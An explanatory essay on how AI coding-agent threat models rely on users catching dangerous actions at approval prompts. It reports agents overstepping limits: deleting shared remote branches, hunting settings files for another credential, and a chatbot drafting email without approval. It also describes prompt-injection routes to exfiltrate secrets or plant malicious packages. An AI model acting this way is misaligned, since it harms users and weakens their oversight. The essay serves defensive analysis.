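# What AI coding agents' threat models assume users will catch

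## Coding agents, approval prompts and threat models

An AI coding agent carries out software tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code, whereas a chat assistant only returns text that the user has to apply by hand. Examples of coding agents include Codex CLI, Copilot CLI and Claude Code, which is made by the AI company Anthropic. Each consists of a language model, which chooses the next action, and an ordinary program, which supplies the model's tools and runs or blocks each action. Anthropic calls this program the harness.

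A coding agent that can run any command can delete a folder as easily as it can compile code, so these tools ask the user for permission at certain points. How much safety this adds depends on what the user notices. Anyone documenting the security design of such a tool has to make an assumption about this, and a common, rather optimistic one is that the user will recognise a dangerous request and refuse it.

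### Fixing a broken build

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder and asks it to fix a broken build. The agent then works in a loop until the task is done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

The agent first opens the error log, searches the source code, and reads the configuration files and perhaps the notes that came with an outside library. The harness allows read-only commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep` without asking the user, so by the time the first prompt appears, the agent may have read a lot of text that the user has never read.

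Next the model proposes a shell command, say `npm run build`. (npm is the usual package manager for JavaScript. It looks up the word "build" in the project's `package.json` file and runs whatever command it finds there.) The harness compares the command with the user's saved rules, and if none of them settles the matter it shows an approval prompt. In the example that Anthropic publishes, for the similar command `npm test`, the prompt consists of a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and the question whether to proceed. The user has four possible answers:

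- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`;
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user;
- no.

That prompt doesn't show what the test script contains. "Yes" approves only that command. "Don't ask again" saves a rule that also applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. "No" stops the agent unless the user adds a comment, in which case the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues.

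A command the user approves runs with the user's own privileges. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as a large and often overlooked attack surface, since a developer's machine tends to hold API tokens, login keys and unpublished source code. Claude Code asks before its file tools touch anything outside the project folder, but this boundary is only a prompt. Anthropic points out that a shell command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can.

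The output goes back to the model, which edits a file (after another approval prompt), runs the build again, and stops when the build passes. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit. The snapshots don't cover remote databases or deployments.

All this describes Claude Code's Manual mode, which most people no longer start in. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode as of version 2.1.283. Auto mode still falls back to prompting the user, for example when the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Users can also write rules that force a prompt for particular commands.

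### The controls around the prompt

An approval prompt is a dialog in which the agent asks the user to allow one action before it runs. A trust dialog is broader. In it, the agent asks once, when the user opens a project, whether they trust the folder. Claude Code normally remembers the answer for each directory.

An allow rule is a user setting that lets a class of commands run without a prompt. It can allow more than the user expects. For example, `devbox run *`, meant for routine work inside a development environment, allows any command after `run`, including one that deletes files. Bypass mode turns off approval prompts. In Claude Code, the flag for it is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, though a few prompts remain, including one for deleting the user's home directory. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside isolated containers or virtual machines.

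An automated reviewer is a model or program that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of the user. Auto mode is an example.

Unlike the controls above, a sandbox relies on the operating system, not the agent, to limit access to files and the network. A harness can inspect a command before it starts, but if the command launches another program, the harness can't monitor what that program does. NVIDIA's security team notes that limits set by the operating system cover every process inside the sandbox, however it started. These limits still restrict what an action can reach after the user approves it, even if the user has stopped paying attention to the prompts.

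Users sometimes stop paying attention to approval prompts. Habituation is the fall in attention to a signal after repeated exposure to it. Approval fatigue is habituation to approval prompts, in which a user who has seen many routine requests approves new ones without examining them. How often this happens has to be measured, and the most relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or automated, refuses. This differs from the share of all prompts that a user declines, because someone who approves almost everything could still have a perfect catch rate if almost everything was safe.

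### Where the user enters a threat model

A threat model is a written account of what a system protects and from whom, which parts it trusts, and what it assumes or leaves out of scope. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, also uses the term "security model" and gives the example of software whose developers expect it to connect only to trusted databases. When a researcher reports a flaw, the maintainers can use the threat model to check whether the behaviour breaks one of their guarantees or is what they expected.

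Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of agent skills that helps open-source maintainers with jobs like sorting security reports, has an unusually complete threat model. The assets are the things worth protecting, such as unpublished vulnerability reports, the identities of the people who sent them, and stored credentials. The adversaries include a reporter who writes mail to manipulate the agent and a hostile repository that a maintainer opens. Magpie's maintainers trust the operator (the person running the agent) but not the people who write outside content. They call the language model a "semi-trusted executor" because outside content can steer it and it can also make mistakes. One assumption is that the runtime enforces the file sandbox whatever the agent does. The exclusions include a malicious operator and an attacker with physical access to the workstation.

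The same scheme applies to the broken build. The assets are the source code, the keys in the developer's home folder and whatever those keys give access to. An adversary is anyone who can write text that the agent will read. The developer, the operating system and the harness count as trusted, and an intruder who already controls the developer's account is out of scope.

The assumption about the user enters at the approval prompt. The harness can guarantee that a command outside the allow rules will not run until the user answers. Magpie, for example, guarantees that every state-changing action waits for the operator's explicit confirmation, provided that the prompts are switched on. But people want a guarantee that no *harmful* command runs. That also depends on the user refusing the harmful ones, which no code in the harness can ensure. If the developer approves a command that uploads the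 keys, the keys are exposed even though the harness worked as designed.

This step is easy to miss because "we trust the user" can mean two things. It can mean that the user has the authority to decide and is not trying to attack the system, which is reasonable to say of someone working on their own machine. It can also mean that the user will spot what is wrong. A well-meaning user with full authority can still be very bad at this.

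### Phishing, files and commands

The security-aware user assumption is that the person using the agent will notice and refuse dangerous requests, messages, files or commands. Not every threat model makes this assumption. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), for example, assumes a developer without specialised security knowledge. The security-aware user assumption usually takes one of three forms, depending on what the user has to recognise.

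A phishing message comes from an attacker who poses as someone the reader trusts. Agents now read mail, issue trackers and code-review comments for their users, and any of these can carry such a message. Magpie's maintainers, for example, class all mail bodies, headers and attachments as untrusted and do not accept a "From" line as proof of authority. A threat model that leaves phishing to the user assumes they will recognize the fake. But the user may see only the agent's summary of the message, or a command the agent proposes after reading it. They may also be less suspicious of the summary than of an unsolicited email, because they chose to give the agent the job.

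A suspicious file in office work might be an unexpected invoice, but in software work it is more often a repository copied from the internet or a skill, which is a file of instructions (sometimes with scripts) that extends an agent's abilities. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) describes attackers who upload malicious skills to public collections, using slight misspellings of popular names or someone else's brand, and wait for developers to download them. The user has to notice that the file is suspicious before installing the skill or accepting the trust dialog, because afterwards the agent treats it as part of a trusted project.

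A **destructive command** deletes or overwrites data or systems in a way that is hard or impossible to undo. `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted work, and `terraform destroy` tears down the servers and databases that a configuration describes. Anyone who knows these tools will recognise both on sight. Other cases depend on facts that the prompt may not show. The command `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties the folder named in the variable `DIR`, but if `DIR` is empty, it starts deleting from the root of the file system. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving agents' shell commands, allows for the possibility that a project's scripts and build files do more than their names suggest, so a developer looking at `npm run build` may not know everything it will do.

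### Attackers and honest errors

An attacker can cause a dangerous request to reach the approval prompt without ever contacting the user. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a project file, and the agent follows them. The sources NVIDIA's team lists are malicious repositories, pull requests, a project's recorded history, and the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session. In the build example, an attacker might write in an outside library's notes that the build needs a preparatory step, and give a command that sends the project's secrets to the attacker's server.

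A harmful action can also reach the approval prompt without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for another token that might work.

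Anthropic sorts the causes of dangerous actions into overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and misaligned models, which pursue a goal of their own. When it published the post, the company reported that it had not seen misaligned models in practice. Only prompt injection requires an outside attacker, but a misaligned model could have the same reasons as an attacker to hide what it is doing.

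What a vigilant user can catch depends on the source of the danger. An attacker can word an injected command so that it looks like routine work in the approval prompt. An overeager or mistaken agent isn't trying to disguise anything, but there is also no fake sender or odd attachment to notice, so skill at spotting phishing and bad files helps only against attackers. Of the three forms of the assumption, only the one about destructive commands covers both sources, and only when the harm is visible in the command.

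### Instructing, approving, reviewing

The user also does several different jobs in the course of one request, and they call for different kinds of attention.

The user gives the instruction before anything has gone wrong, and the instruction can be vague. "Fix the build" doesn't specify whether the agent may upgrade a library, delete a cache or change a setting on a shared server. The user may not have thought about any of these until they see the approval prompt.

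Users approve actions one at a time in the middle of the work, often with less context than the agent has. Saving an allow rule or accepting a trust dialog is also a form of approval, because it permits actions that the agent has not yet proposed.

Reviewing the result means reading the changed code and checking that it works. Some settings leave more of the work to this stage. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that accepts file edits without asking, for people who would rather read all the changes afterwards. Some dangers also have to be caught mainly at this stage. *PRECEPT* (2026), a paper on how agents can learn from their own security failures, assumes in its threat model that a non-malicious agent writes vulnerable code during an ordinary task, and that an attacker exploits it once the software is in use. In such a case, the agent runs no dangerous command that the user could reject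 at an approval prompt.

A reviewer can reject a bad edit, but review comes too late to undo other harms, such as a command sending a key to someone else's server. For "the user" to prevent that leak, as a threat model may assume, the user must stop the command at the approval prompt.

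## What published threat models assume about the user

Some projects write down what they expect of the person at the approval prompt, while others leave readers to infer it from the setup instructions and advice to users. Apache Magpie's maintainers write it down in their threat model, which they revised in November 2026 after answering its open questions on the record and checking the answers against the code. The model now lists 36 properties that they claim for Magpie and 17 that they disclaim.

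### A competent operator and a negligent one

Magpie's maintainers trust the operator because this person owns the machine and approves every state change, meaning any action that alters an issue, a repository, a mailbox or a similar record. Their threat model also holds only if the maintainer who reviews an agent-written fix is competent and acts in good faith, because human review is "the final defence against subtle agent error". They kept this second assumption from a May 2026 version.

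The maintainers acknowledge that a reviewer who approves the agent's fixes without checking them has in effect turned the supervised mode into an autonomous one, which Magpie doesn't offer and the threat model excludes. They also don't support running state-changing skills with the approval prompts off, except for one development tool that works inside its own sandbox. Nothing detects this unsupported use at runtime. Careless approval would be even harder to detect, since it takes the same keypress as careful approval.

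Operators must read every proposed state change before approving it, review third-party skill sources before adding them, and limit what each access token can do.

Yet the same threat model includes a "negligent insider" among its adversaries, a member of the security team with legitimate access and no bad intentions who accidentally pastes confidential text into a public place or loosens a setting. In one scenario, a maintainer debugging a login problem lets the agent read the credentials folder and forgets to undo the change, and the agent reads the credentials on its next run. An automated check catches such an edit in a pull request but not on the maintainer's own machine, and the maintainers accept that risk.

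The same person can be both the final defence and an adversary, because people can review code well and still forget to revert a setting. There are two defences against the negligent insider. One is the approval prompt, which is meant to make a person look again before anything becomes public, so it depends on the attention of someone who has just been careless. The other is a redactor, a program that removes private data whether or not anyone is paying attention.

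The maintainers also rely on human attention to defend against deliberate attacks. Their list of threats includes a security report whose hidden instructions lead the agent to propose a patch that reverts an earlier security fix or weakens a check. The countermeasures are the redactor and human review. The redactor mainly strips out personal data, so the defense presumably depends mostly on the reviewer.

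### One attack, three rulings

Magpie's triagers run each reported flaw through a fixed series of checks against the threat model, and the first check that matches determines what happens to the report.

Suppose a researcher reports that a stranger's comment on a public issue told the agent to close a different issue. The agent closed it without an approval prompt, because Magpie's shipped settings had no rule telling the harness to ask before that command. The triager would go through these questions:

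1. Is this a known non-finding? No, that list is still empty.
2. Is the component unsupported? No, Magpie supports its issue-handling skills.
3. Is the configuration unsupported? No, the researcher had prompts on.
4. Did a dependency fail while Magpie used it as documented? No, the harness followed the settings Magpie gave it.
5. Does the attack require control of a trusted input? No, issue comments are untrusted.
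6. Does the attacker need an excluded capability, such as running code under the operator's account? No, they only need to be able to comment.
7. Do the maintainers disclaim the property at stake? No. They disclaim any guarantee that the language model follows its skill, but the complaint here is about a missing prompt.
8. Does the flaw violate a claimed property? Yes, because every state-changing action should wait for the operator's confirmation.

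The report is therefore valid, with high severity. This has a precedent in the maintainers' test of the procedure on about 40 items from Magpie's history, where an item that included missing "ask" rules came out as valid, partly under the same claim.

If the researcher had turned the prompts off, the triager would stop at question 3 and close the report as outside the threat model, before reaching the stranger's comment.

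In a third version, the prompt appears and the maintainer approves it without reading it. The claim in question 8 still holds, because the operator did confirm the action. If the researcher complains that the agent obeyed a stranger, the disclaimer in question 7 probably applies, and the triager closes the report as "by design". A triager who thought the disclaimer didn't fit would have to escalate the report as a gap in the threat model.

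In all three versions, the agent obeys the same comment and wrongly closes the issue. The ruling depends on whether the operator had a chance to refuse and, if so, whether they gave it up in advance or just didn't use it.

This approach is defensible because Magpie's maintainers can't stop people from turning prompts off, and they could do little about reports that amount to "if the user approves something harmful, harm follows". They also limit their own discretion by barring triagers from closing a report on the basis of an assumption that no maintainer has confirmed. The exclusion for disabled prompts counts only because a maintainer confirmed it in November 2026. The ruling settles who is responsible for the harm, but it isn't evidence that operators read their prompts. A project could close every such report correctly even if most of its users approved everything.

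### What Claude Code and Codex leave to the user

Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes Codex, describe the security of their coding agents in product documentation. Neither company labels its assumptions about the user as clearly as Magpie's maintainers do, but readers can infer them from what the user has to decide and what happens if the user decides badly.

Anthropic's written position has changed a lot in about a year. In September 2025, its security page described a tool that was read-only by default and asked for explicit permission to do anything more, and said that approving shell commands gave the user "direct control". The following month, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing features meant to let the agent work more autonomously with fewer prompts. The June 2026 version of the security page still included the wording about explicit permission. By late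 November 2026, with auto mode as the default, Anthropic had added the qualifier "In Manual mode" to several of the listed protections, including explicit approval of sensitive operations.

In Manual mode, the user judges each edit and most commands. Claude Code prompts the user about any shell command it can't fully analyse, even if an allow rule covers part of it, though sandboxed commands can run without that prompt. Anthropic advises users to review suggested commands before approving them and to verify changes to critical files.

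This advice is sound, but the approval prompt may not give the user enough to review, as with `npm run build`. Of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved such uninformative prompts, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without prompts.

In either mode, users must decide whether to trust a project folder and which MCP servers to connect. MCP servers are programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic recommends that users write their own servers or choose providers they trust. It checks connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it doesn't audit the security of any server. Users can't find every server by reading the project's configuration file, because plugins and other settings can add more.

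Other protections don't depend on the user noticing a problem. In cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic, the agent runs in an isolated virtual machine and never holds the user's GitHub credential. It reaches GitHub through a proxy that rejects branch deletions. The proxy would stop the agent from accidentally deleting remote branches, as happened in a case from Anthropic's incident log, even if the user had approved the deletion.

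OpenAI's Codex documentation from the first half of 2026 separates the sandbox mode, which sets what commands can do, from the approval policy, which sets when Codex must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, and on a local machine the operating system typically confines the agent to the current workspace. Codex can therefore do much of its routine work without asking, and the user mostly has to judge requests to cross a boundary, such as leaving the sandbox or using the network. Users can also write rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands outside the sandbox, based on how the command begins.

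The user's first decision is again about the folder. OpenAI recommends letting Codex write in folders under version control but only read in folders without it, presumably because version control makes bad edits easier to undo. OpenAI also tells users to be careful about enabling network access or web search, because of prompt injection. This advice is easier to follow when changing the setting than afterwards, when the agent is reading pages the user hasn't seen.

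Codex also has an automated reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that answers, in place of the user, requests to cross the sandbox boundary, while the sandbox keeps the same limits.

The table sorts these setups by how much they depend on the user noticing something during approval or review. The grades are judgements about the documentation, and neither company uses them.

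| Setup | What the user must judge | What works without the user | Assumed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie, agent-written fixes | Whether a patch contains a subtle error | Sandbox and command checks, if the operator installs them | Attentive expert |
| Claude Code, Manual mode without the sandbox | Most commands and all edits | Prompts for commands that match no rule | Attentive expert |
| Claude Code, Manual mode with the sandbox | Edits and requests outside the sandbox | Operating-system limits on shell commands | Trusted but fallible approver |
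| Codex with user approvals | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Operating-system limits, network off by default | Trusted but fallible approver |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Folder, MCP servers, occasional prompts | Reviewing model, the user's deny rules | Little vigilance |
| Codex with auto-review | Folder, network settings | Reviewer agent, the same sandbox | Little vigilance |

An "attentive expert" has to be right because there are few other safeguards. A "trusted but fallible approver" still makes decisions, but fewer of them, and the sandbox limits the damage from mistakes made inside it. A user who approves every request to leave the sandbox loses most of that protection.

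All of these setups assume some vigilance. Even with an automated reviewer, someone has to choose the folder and the tools, and the reviewer's own errors become the main concern. Magpie fits two grades because its maintainers need an attentive expert to review patches but also plan for a negligent insider, a trusted person who makes mistakes.

### Changes that look harmless in the prompt

Some researchers think it's a mistake to rely heavily on the user's attention. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Preventing harm would then depend much less on whether the user is alert.

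"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" considers ten kinds of agent, including a coding agent that reads online documentation, installs packages and pushes commits. The simplest design it considers asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. The paper objects that people use coding agents to automate work, and constant confirmation takes away much of that benefit. It also objects that a hijacked agent can often reach its goal without taking any action that looks sensitive.

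Suppose an attacker wants a malicious package on the developer's machine. If the agent asks to install it, the prompt at least shows the package's name. The agent can instead add a line to the source code that imports the package. The build fails because the package is missing, and the developer installs it to fix the error. Similarly, to steal data, the agent can write a web request into the program instead of sending a suspicious one itself. The request is then sent when someone runs the code.

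In both cases the user may see only an ordinary code edit, and has a chance of catching the attack only by reading that edit closely. Magpie's maintainers rely on their competent reviewer to do the same. This assumption is more plausible for them than for users in general, since a maintainer reviewing a patch to their own project knows the code and expects to be held responsible for the result. But the attack needs only one line that looks normal, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that there are many ways to hide such a line.

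They offer two alternatives. One is a sandbox in which the agent can use only trusted documentation and code while performing sensitive actions. The other, which they consider the safest, uses two language models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documentation and converts it into a strict description of the available functions, for example with method names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent receives only this description, which leaves an attacker very little room for instructions.

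This restriction makes the agent less useful because it can't read explanations or examples in third-party documentation, and a developer might reasonably reject it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that usefulness and security conflict. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for narrower purposes.

They still include confirmation in an appendix of practices that agents should adopt where possible, with warnings about mental fatigue and about people ignoring information they find annoying. They show that attacks can get past an attentive user, but they don't report what share of attacks such a user would catch.

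### Two surveys of permission systems

Two surveys from 2026 cover more of the field than Magpie, Claude Code and Codex, and they reach rather different conclusions about how much to ask of the user.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Six define no threat model. The most common adversary in the other 15, found in ten of them, is a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or falls for prompt injection. The paper classifies the threat models by adversary and by the adversary's goal, and neither set of categories includes a user who approves the wrong thing.

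That gap may partly reflect how the proposals work. Over half of them try to reduce the effort of setting permissions, for instance by predicting a policy from the user's request, and only three ask the user to judge individual actions as their main method of enforcement. A wrong answer at a prompt matters less in a system with few prompts. But two proposals rely on the user's past choices instead. They update their policies from those choices and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update, so one hasty "yes" could shape later decisions.

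Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four, including Codex, relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. When an agent didn't prompt the user, it tended to use an automated reviewer that the user could barely see or control. Codex did better than most here, with a separate auto-review setting that was off by default. But the setting covered every tool in the session, so a user couldn't keep manual approval for one risky tool.

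Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They found a large difference between what companies ship and what researchers study:

| Mechanism | Papers | Production systems (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets boundaries, such as permitted folders | 4 | 16 |
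| The user approves actions as they come up | 5 | 15 |
| The user writes rules | 13 | 14 |
| The user labels data as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| A model checks actions against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agent security is mainly a problem of interaction between agents and people. Their central argument is that requests like "fix this bug" leave much of the user's intent unstated, and a better model can't recover information the user never gave. An automated reviewer may also fall for the same injected text as the agent it is checking. Because the user knows what they wanted, Wang and colleagues consider human participation indispensable with current models.

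According to the paper, approval prompts don't work well today, and security research wrongly assumes a "perfect user" who reads every warning and never clicks "allow" out of fatigue. Another popular mechanism lets users set boundaries at the start, but they have to foresee what the task will need, and each "always allow" widens those boundaries. Only two of the 21 systems let users narrow them again. Many products also accept rules in plain language, but rely on the agent's own model to follow them.

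The argument from intent is strong for cases like the branch clean-up, where only the user knew which branches they meant. It is weaker for cases like `npm run build`, where the danger is in a script the user hasn't read. The user knows exactly what they want, but that doesn't help them much in predicting what the command will do.

Wang and colleagues also treat the spread of human approval as evidence that it works better than the automated alternatives, which doesn't seem to follow. The figures show that approval prompts are practical to ship, but companies might ship them because they are cheap to build or because they put the decision on the user. Products have also changed since April. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Claude Code's auto mode isn't a clean counterexample, because the user's own rules still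 apply and some actions still require approval. But it is now the default, so it's hard to say that the industry has settled on human approval.

Both surveys describe frequent prompts as a serious problem. Wang and colleagues want to redesign them so that people make fewer, better-informed decisions. Michael and Roesner put more weight on enforcement that doesn't need the user, while still letting the user see and change the rules. For a threat model, the difference is largely whether it relies on the user's judgement to stop an attack or to set limits in advance.

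### Users who don't program

The assumption that users are security-aware is somewhat more likely to hold for developers, who can at least read a command. Some users of chatbots and desktop agents can't, and Michael and Roesner tested several of these products.

Michael and Roesner found that once a user had allowed Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to read or delete files in a folder, there was no way to permanently withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the history and kept it. The user could only turn to the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstall the app. This makes the user's first decision important, and they make it before seeing what the agent does with the folder.

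The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", which sounds as if the user will decide. In one test it created an email draft without asking, and when Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Users could prevent this only by disabling the tool entirely. ChatGPT's approval requests differed between modes, so a user couldn't rely on one mode to predict the other. In ordinary chat mode, it asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission. In agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, it opened Gmail without asking, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser.

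Inexperienced users may also accept the agent's proposals too readily. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite earlier research in which lay people often relied too heavily on algorithmic output, while experts tended to ignore useful suggestions. They also describe an attack that even careful readers would miss. In their example, a medical chatbot passes a patient's message to a doctor, who would probably notice an obviously malicious instruction. But the doctor couldn't notice an instruction written in special characters that a language model reads and the screen doesn't display.

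## What has to happen for a user to catch a dangerous action

Threat models that rely on the user tend to treat a catch as one event, in which a dangerous action comes up and the user refuses it. In practice at least five things have to go right, and the user controls only some of them:

1. The harness asks the user before the action runs.
2. The prompt shows what the action will really do.
3. The user reads the prompt.
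4. The user understands the consequences.
5. The user refuses.

A user can catch a dangerous action only if the agent asks for approval and the prompt shows enough to recognize the danger. An allow rule can let the action run without a prompt. If a prompt does appear but displays only `npm run build`, the user may not be able to tell what the command will do.

### Cranor's framework

These five steps condense a longer checklist from Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), which was meant to help designers work out why people fail at security tasks. She adapted a model from research on warnings, in which a communication reaches a person, who processes it in stages, and some behaviour follows. She counts attackers as threats to a system, but also well-meaning people who don't understand a task or don't care about it. Magpie's "negligent insider" is a similar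 idea.

Most of the five steps have a counterpart in Cranor's framework. When someone fails at a security task because nothing alerted them to it, she attributes the failure at least partly to the missing communication, which corresponds to the harness never prompting the user. She divides reading into noticing a message and staying with it long enough to process it, and habituation can weaken both. Understanding includes knowing what to do about the danger and recognising that something learned elsewhere applies here. Refusing depends on the person's beliefs, motivation and ability to act. In one study she discusses, a user who went past a browser's phishing warning explained that, because the browser still offered a way through to the site, "I figured it couldn't be that bad". An approval prompt with a "yes" button could easily give the same impression.

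The second step fits Cranor's framework less well. She considers interference, such as an attacker who blocks or fakes a security message. But the prompt for `npm run build` lacks information the user needs, even though it arrives intact and is accurate.

She distinguishes warnings, which tell people about a hazard they should act on immediately, from notices, which give people information to make their own judgement. An approval prompt interrupts the user like a warning, but usually no software has detected a hazard. The user has to spot any hazard themselves, often with less information than a good notice would provide.

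Cranor also borrows a classification of errors from the psychologist James Reason that applies easily to approval prompts. A mistake is following a plan that can't work, such as approving any command whose name looks familiar. A lapse is forgetting a planned step, such as opening the build script before approving. A slip is doing something other than what was intended, such as pressing "don't ask again" instead of "yes". Training might help with the mistake, but it would do little about the slip, which depends more on where the buttons are.

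### Monitoring an agent that is usually right

Users who answer approval prompts are also monitoring an automated system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research that distinguishes appropriate reliance on automation from misuse and disuse. Misuse means relying on a system too much, for example by approving a command because the last fifty were fine. Disuse means relying on it too little, and a developer who checks every command by hand may find that the agent no longer saves time.

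They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The time a prompt spends on screen is therefore not a reliable sign that someone has read it carefully.

A later review may also find no trace of a careless approval, because an agent's actions may never show up in the code it produces, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out. The paper adds that researchers know little about whether developers who review code carefully are equally careful with approval prompts.

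### The catch rate as a product

The catch rate is the probability that all five steps succeed for a dangerous action. Let A mean that the harness asks, S that the prompt shows the real action, R that the user reads it, U that they understand it, and N that they answer "no". Then:

catch rate = P(A) × P(S | A) × P(R | A, S) × P(U | A, S, R) × P(N | A, S, R, U)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the cases in which every earlier step succeeded. For example, the third factor is the share of dangerous, properly displayed prompts that users read. This may differ from the share of all prompts they read, because an unusual command can attract attention.

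As an example with invented numbers, suppose the five probabilities are 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions. The harness prompts users on 600 of them, and 540 of those prompts show the real action. Users read 270 of those 540, understand 162 and refuse about 146. The catch rate is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.15.

Each of the five steps has a fair chance of succeeding, and two of them succeed nine times out of ten, yet about 85% of the dangerous actions go ahead. Even if every step succeeded 90% of the time, users would catch only 59% of dangerous actions. To catch 90%, every step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

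An experiment that shows participants every dangerous action sets the first factor to 1. With the other four values unchanged, the catch rate in the example would be 24%. People can therefore catch a larger share of dangerous actions in the laboratory than they would at work, where allow rules let some actions run without asking the user.

The formula is a simplification. Cranor warns that her framework is a checklist and that people may skip or repeat steps. A suspicious developer can make up for a failure at the second step by opening the build script. The formula also leaves out some dangerous actions that users refuse by luck, for instance because they are busy and say no to everything.

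### Which step a remedy improves

The next table uses the same invented values. The third column gives the catch rate if that step never failed and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Example value | Catch rate if perfect | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness asks | 0.6 | 24% | Narrower allow rules, rules that force a prompt |
| Prompt shows the real action | 0.9 | 16% | A list of the files that the command changes |
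| User reads | 0.5 | 29% | Fewer routine prompts, a distinct look for serious ones |
| User understands | 0.6 | 24% | A plain statement of the risk, training |
| User refuses | 0.9 | 16% | A safer alternative beside "no", or no "yes" option at all |

Perfecting any one step would still leave users catching less than 30% of dangerous actions. But if the probabilities of reading and understanding both rose to 0.9, users would catch about 39%.

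Some remedies help one step and harm another. Suppose the harness starts asking about every action, which raises the first value from 0.6 to 1. If the extra prompts wear users down so that they read 30% of them instead of 50%, the catch rate doesn't change. Cranor writes that frequent, intrusive warnings about minor hazards may teach people to ignore similar warnings about severe ones.

According to Cranor, how well people apply their training depends partly on how closely its examples resemble the real situation. A developer who has practised on fake bank emails may not think of that training when an agent quotes a library's setup notes.

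Taking away the "yes" option removes the decision from the user, and Cranor recommends considering this wherever software can decide better than a person. Early anti-virus programs asked the user about every virus they found, but by 2008 many repaired or quarantined infected files automatically. Cranor would still involve people where the decision depends on context that a computer can't easily capture, such as which branches a developer meant to delete.

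### What the user can see

The probabilities also depend on the kind of danger, because a user can react only to cues they see. Some cues are in the prompt, some depend on facts about the user's machine, and some never reach the user because the agent has read the content for them.

| Danger | Cues the prompt can show | Facts the user must know or look up | Cues lost when the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
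| Phishing message | A web address or recipient in the proposed command | Whether the user has the account or software that the message mentions | The sender's address, the wording, the layout |
| Attachment or project file | A file name, a folder, a script name | What the file runs and which keys it can reach | The contents, including any odd instructions |
| Destructive command | `rm`, `--hard`, a file path | Variable values, build files, backups | The text that led the agent to propose the command |

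A phishing email might claim to come from a package registry and ask maintainers to download a new security tool. Someone reading it in a mail program might notice the odd sender or the urgent tone. If an agent reads the email instead and proposes a download command, the web address may be the only cue the user still sees.

Users can't rely on a web address to tell them that a site is genuine, though reading it carefully can expose some fakes. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, traces how phishers moved from bare numeric addresses to lookalikes such as `paypa1.com`, and then to `www.paypal.com.evil.com`, where the owner's domain, `evil.com`, comes at the end. Bank of Ireland ran its real online banking at `www.365online.com`, which doesn't include the bank's name.

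A harness could preserve the other cues by copying them into the prompt. An agent that reads the raw email has access to the sender's address and to the true destination of each link, which a mail program may hide behind friendly text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly recommend showing users which data led to an agent's output, though they caution that such attributions are hard to make robust.

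Cranor gives email attachments as an example of something a person may judge better than a computer. The recipient knows whether they were expecting an invoice. Such knowledge helps a developer decide whether to open a stranger's repository, but it helps much less in judging a file deep inside it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, the standard build command for the Rust language, on a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key (used to log in to other machines) and changes their command-line settings. The user sees only an ordinary build command in the prompt. To catch the attack, they would have to know what the build script does, and they probably didn't choose the dependency.

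Destructive commands leave the most evidence in the prompt. In one report from the same paper, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The command line treats an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. A developer who read the command and knew this rule would have had enough information to stop it.

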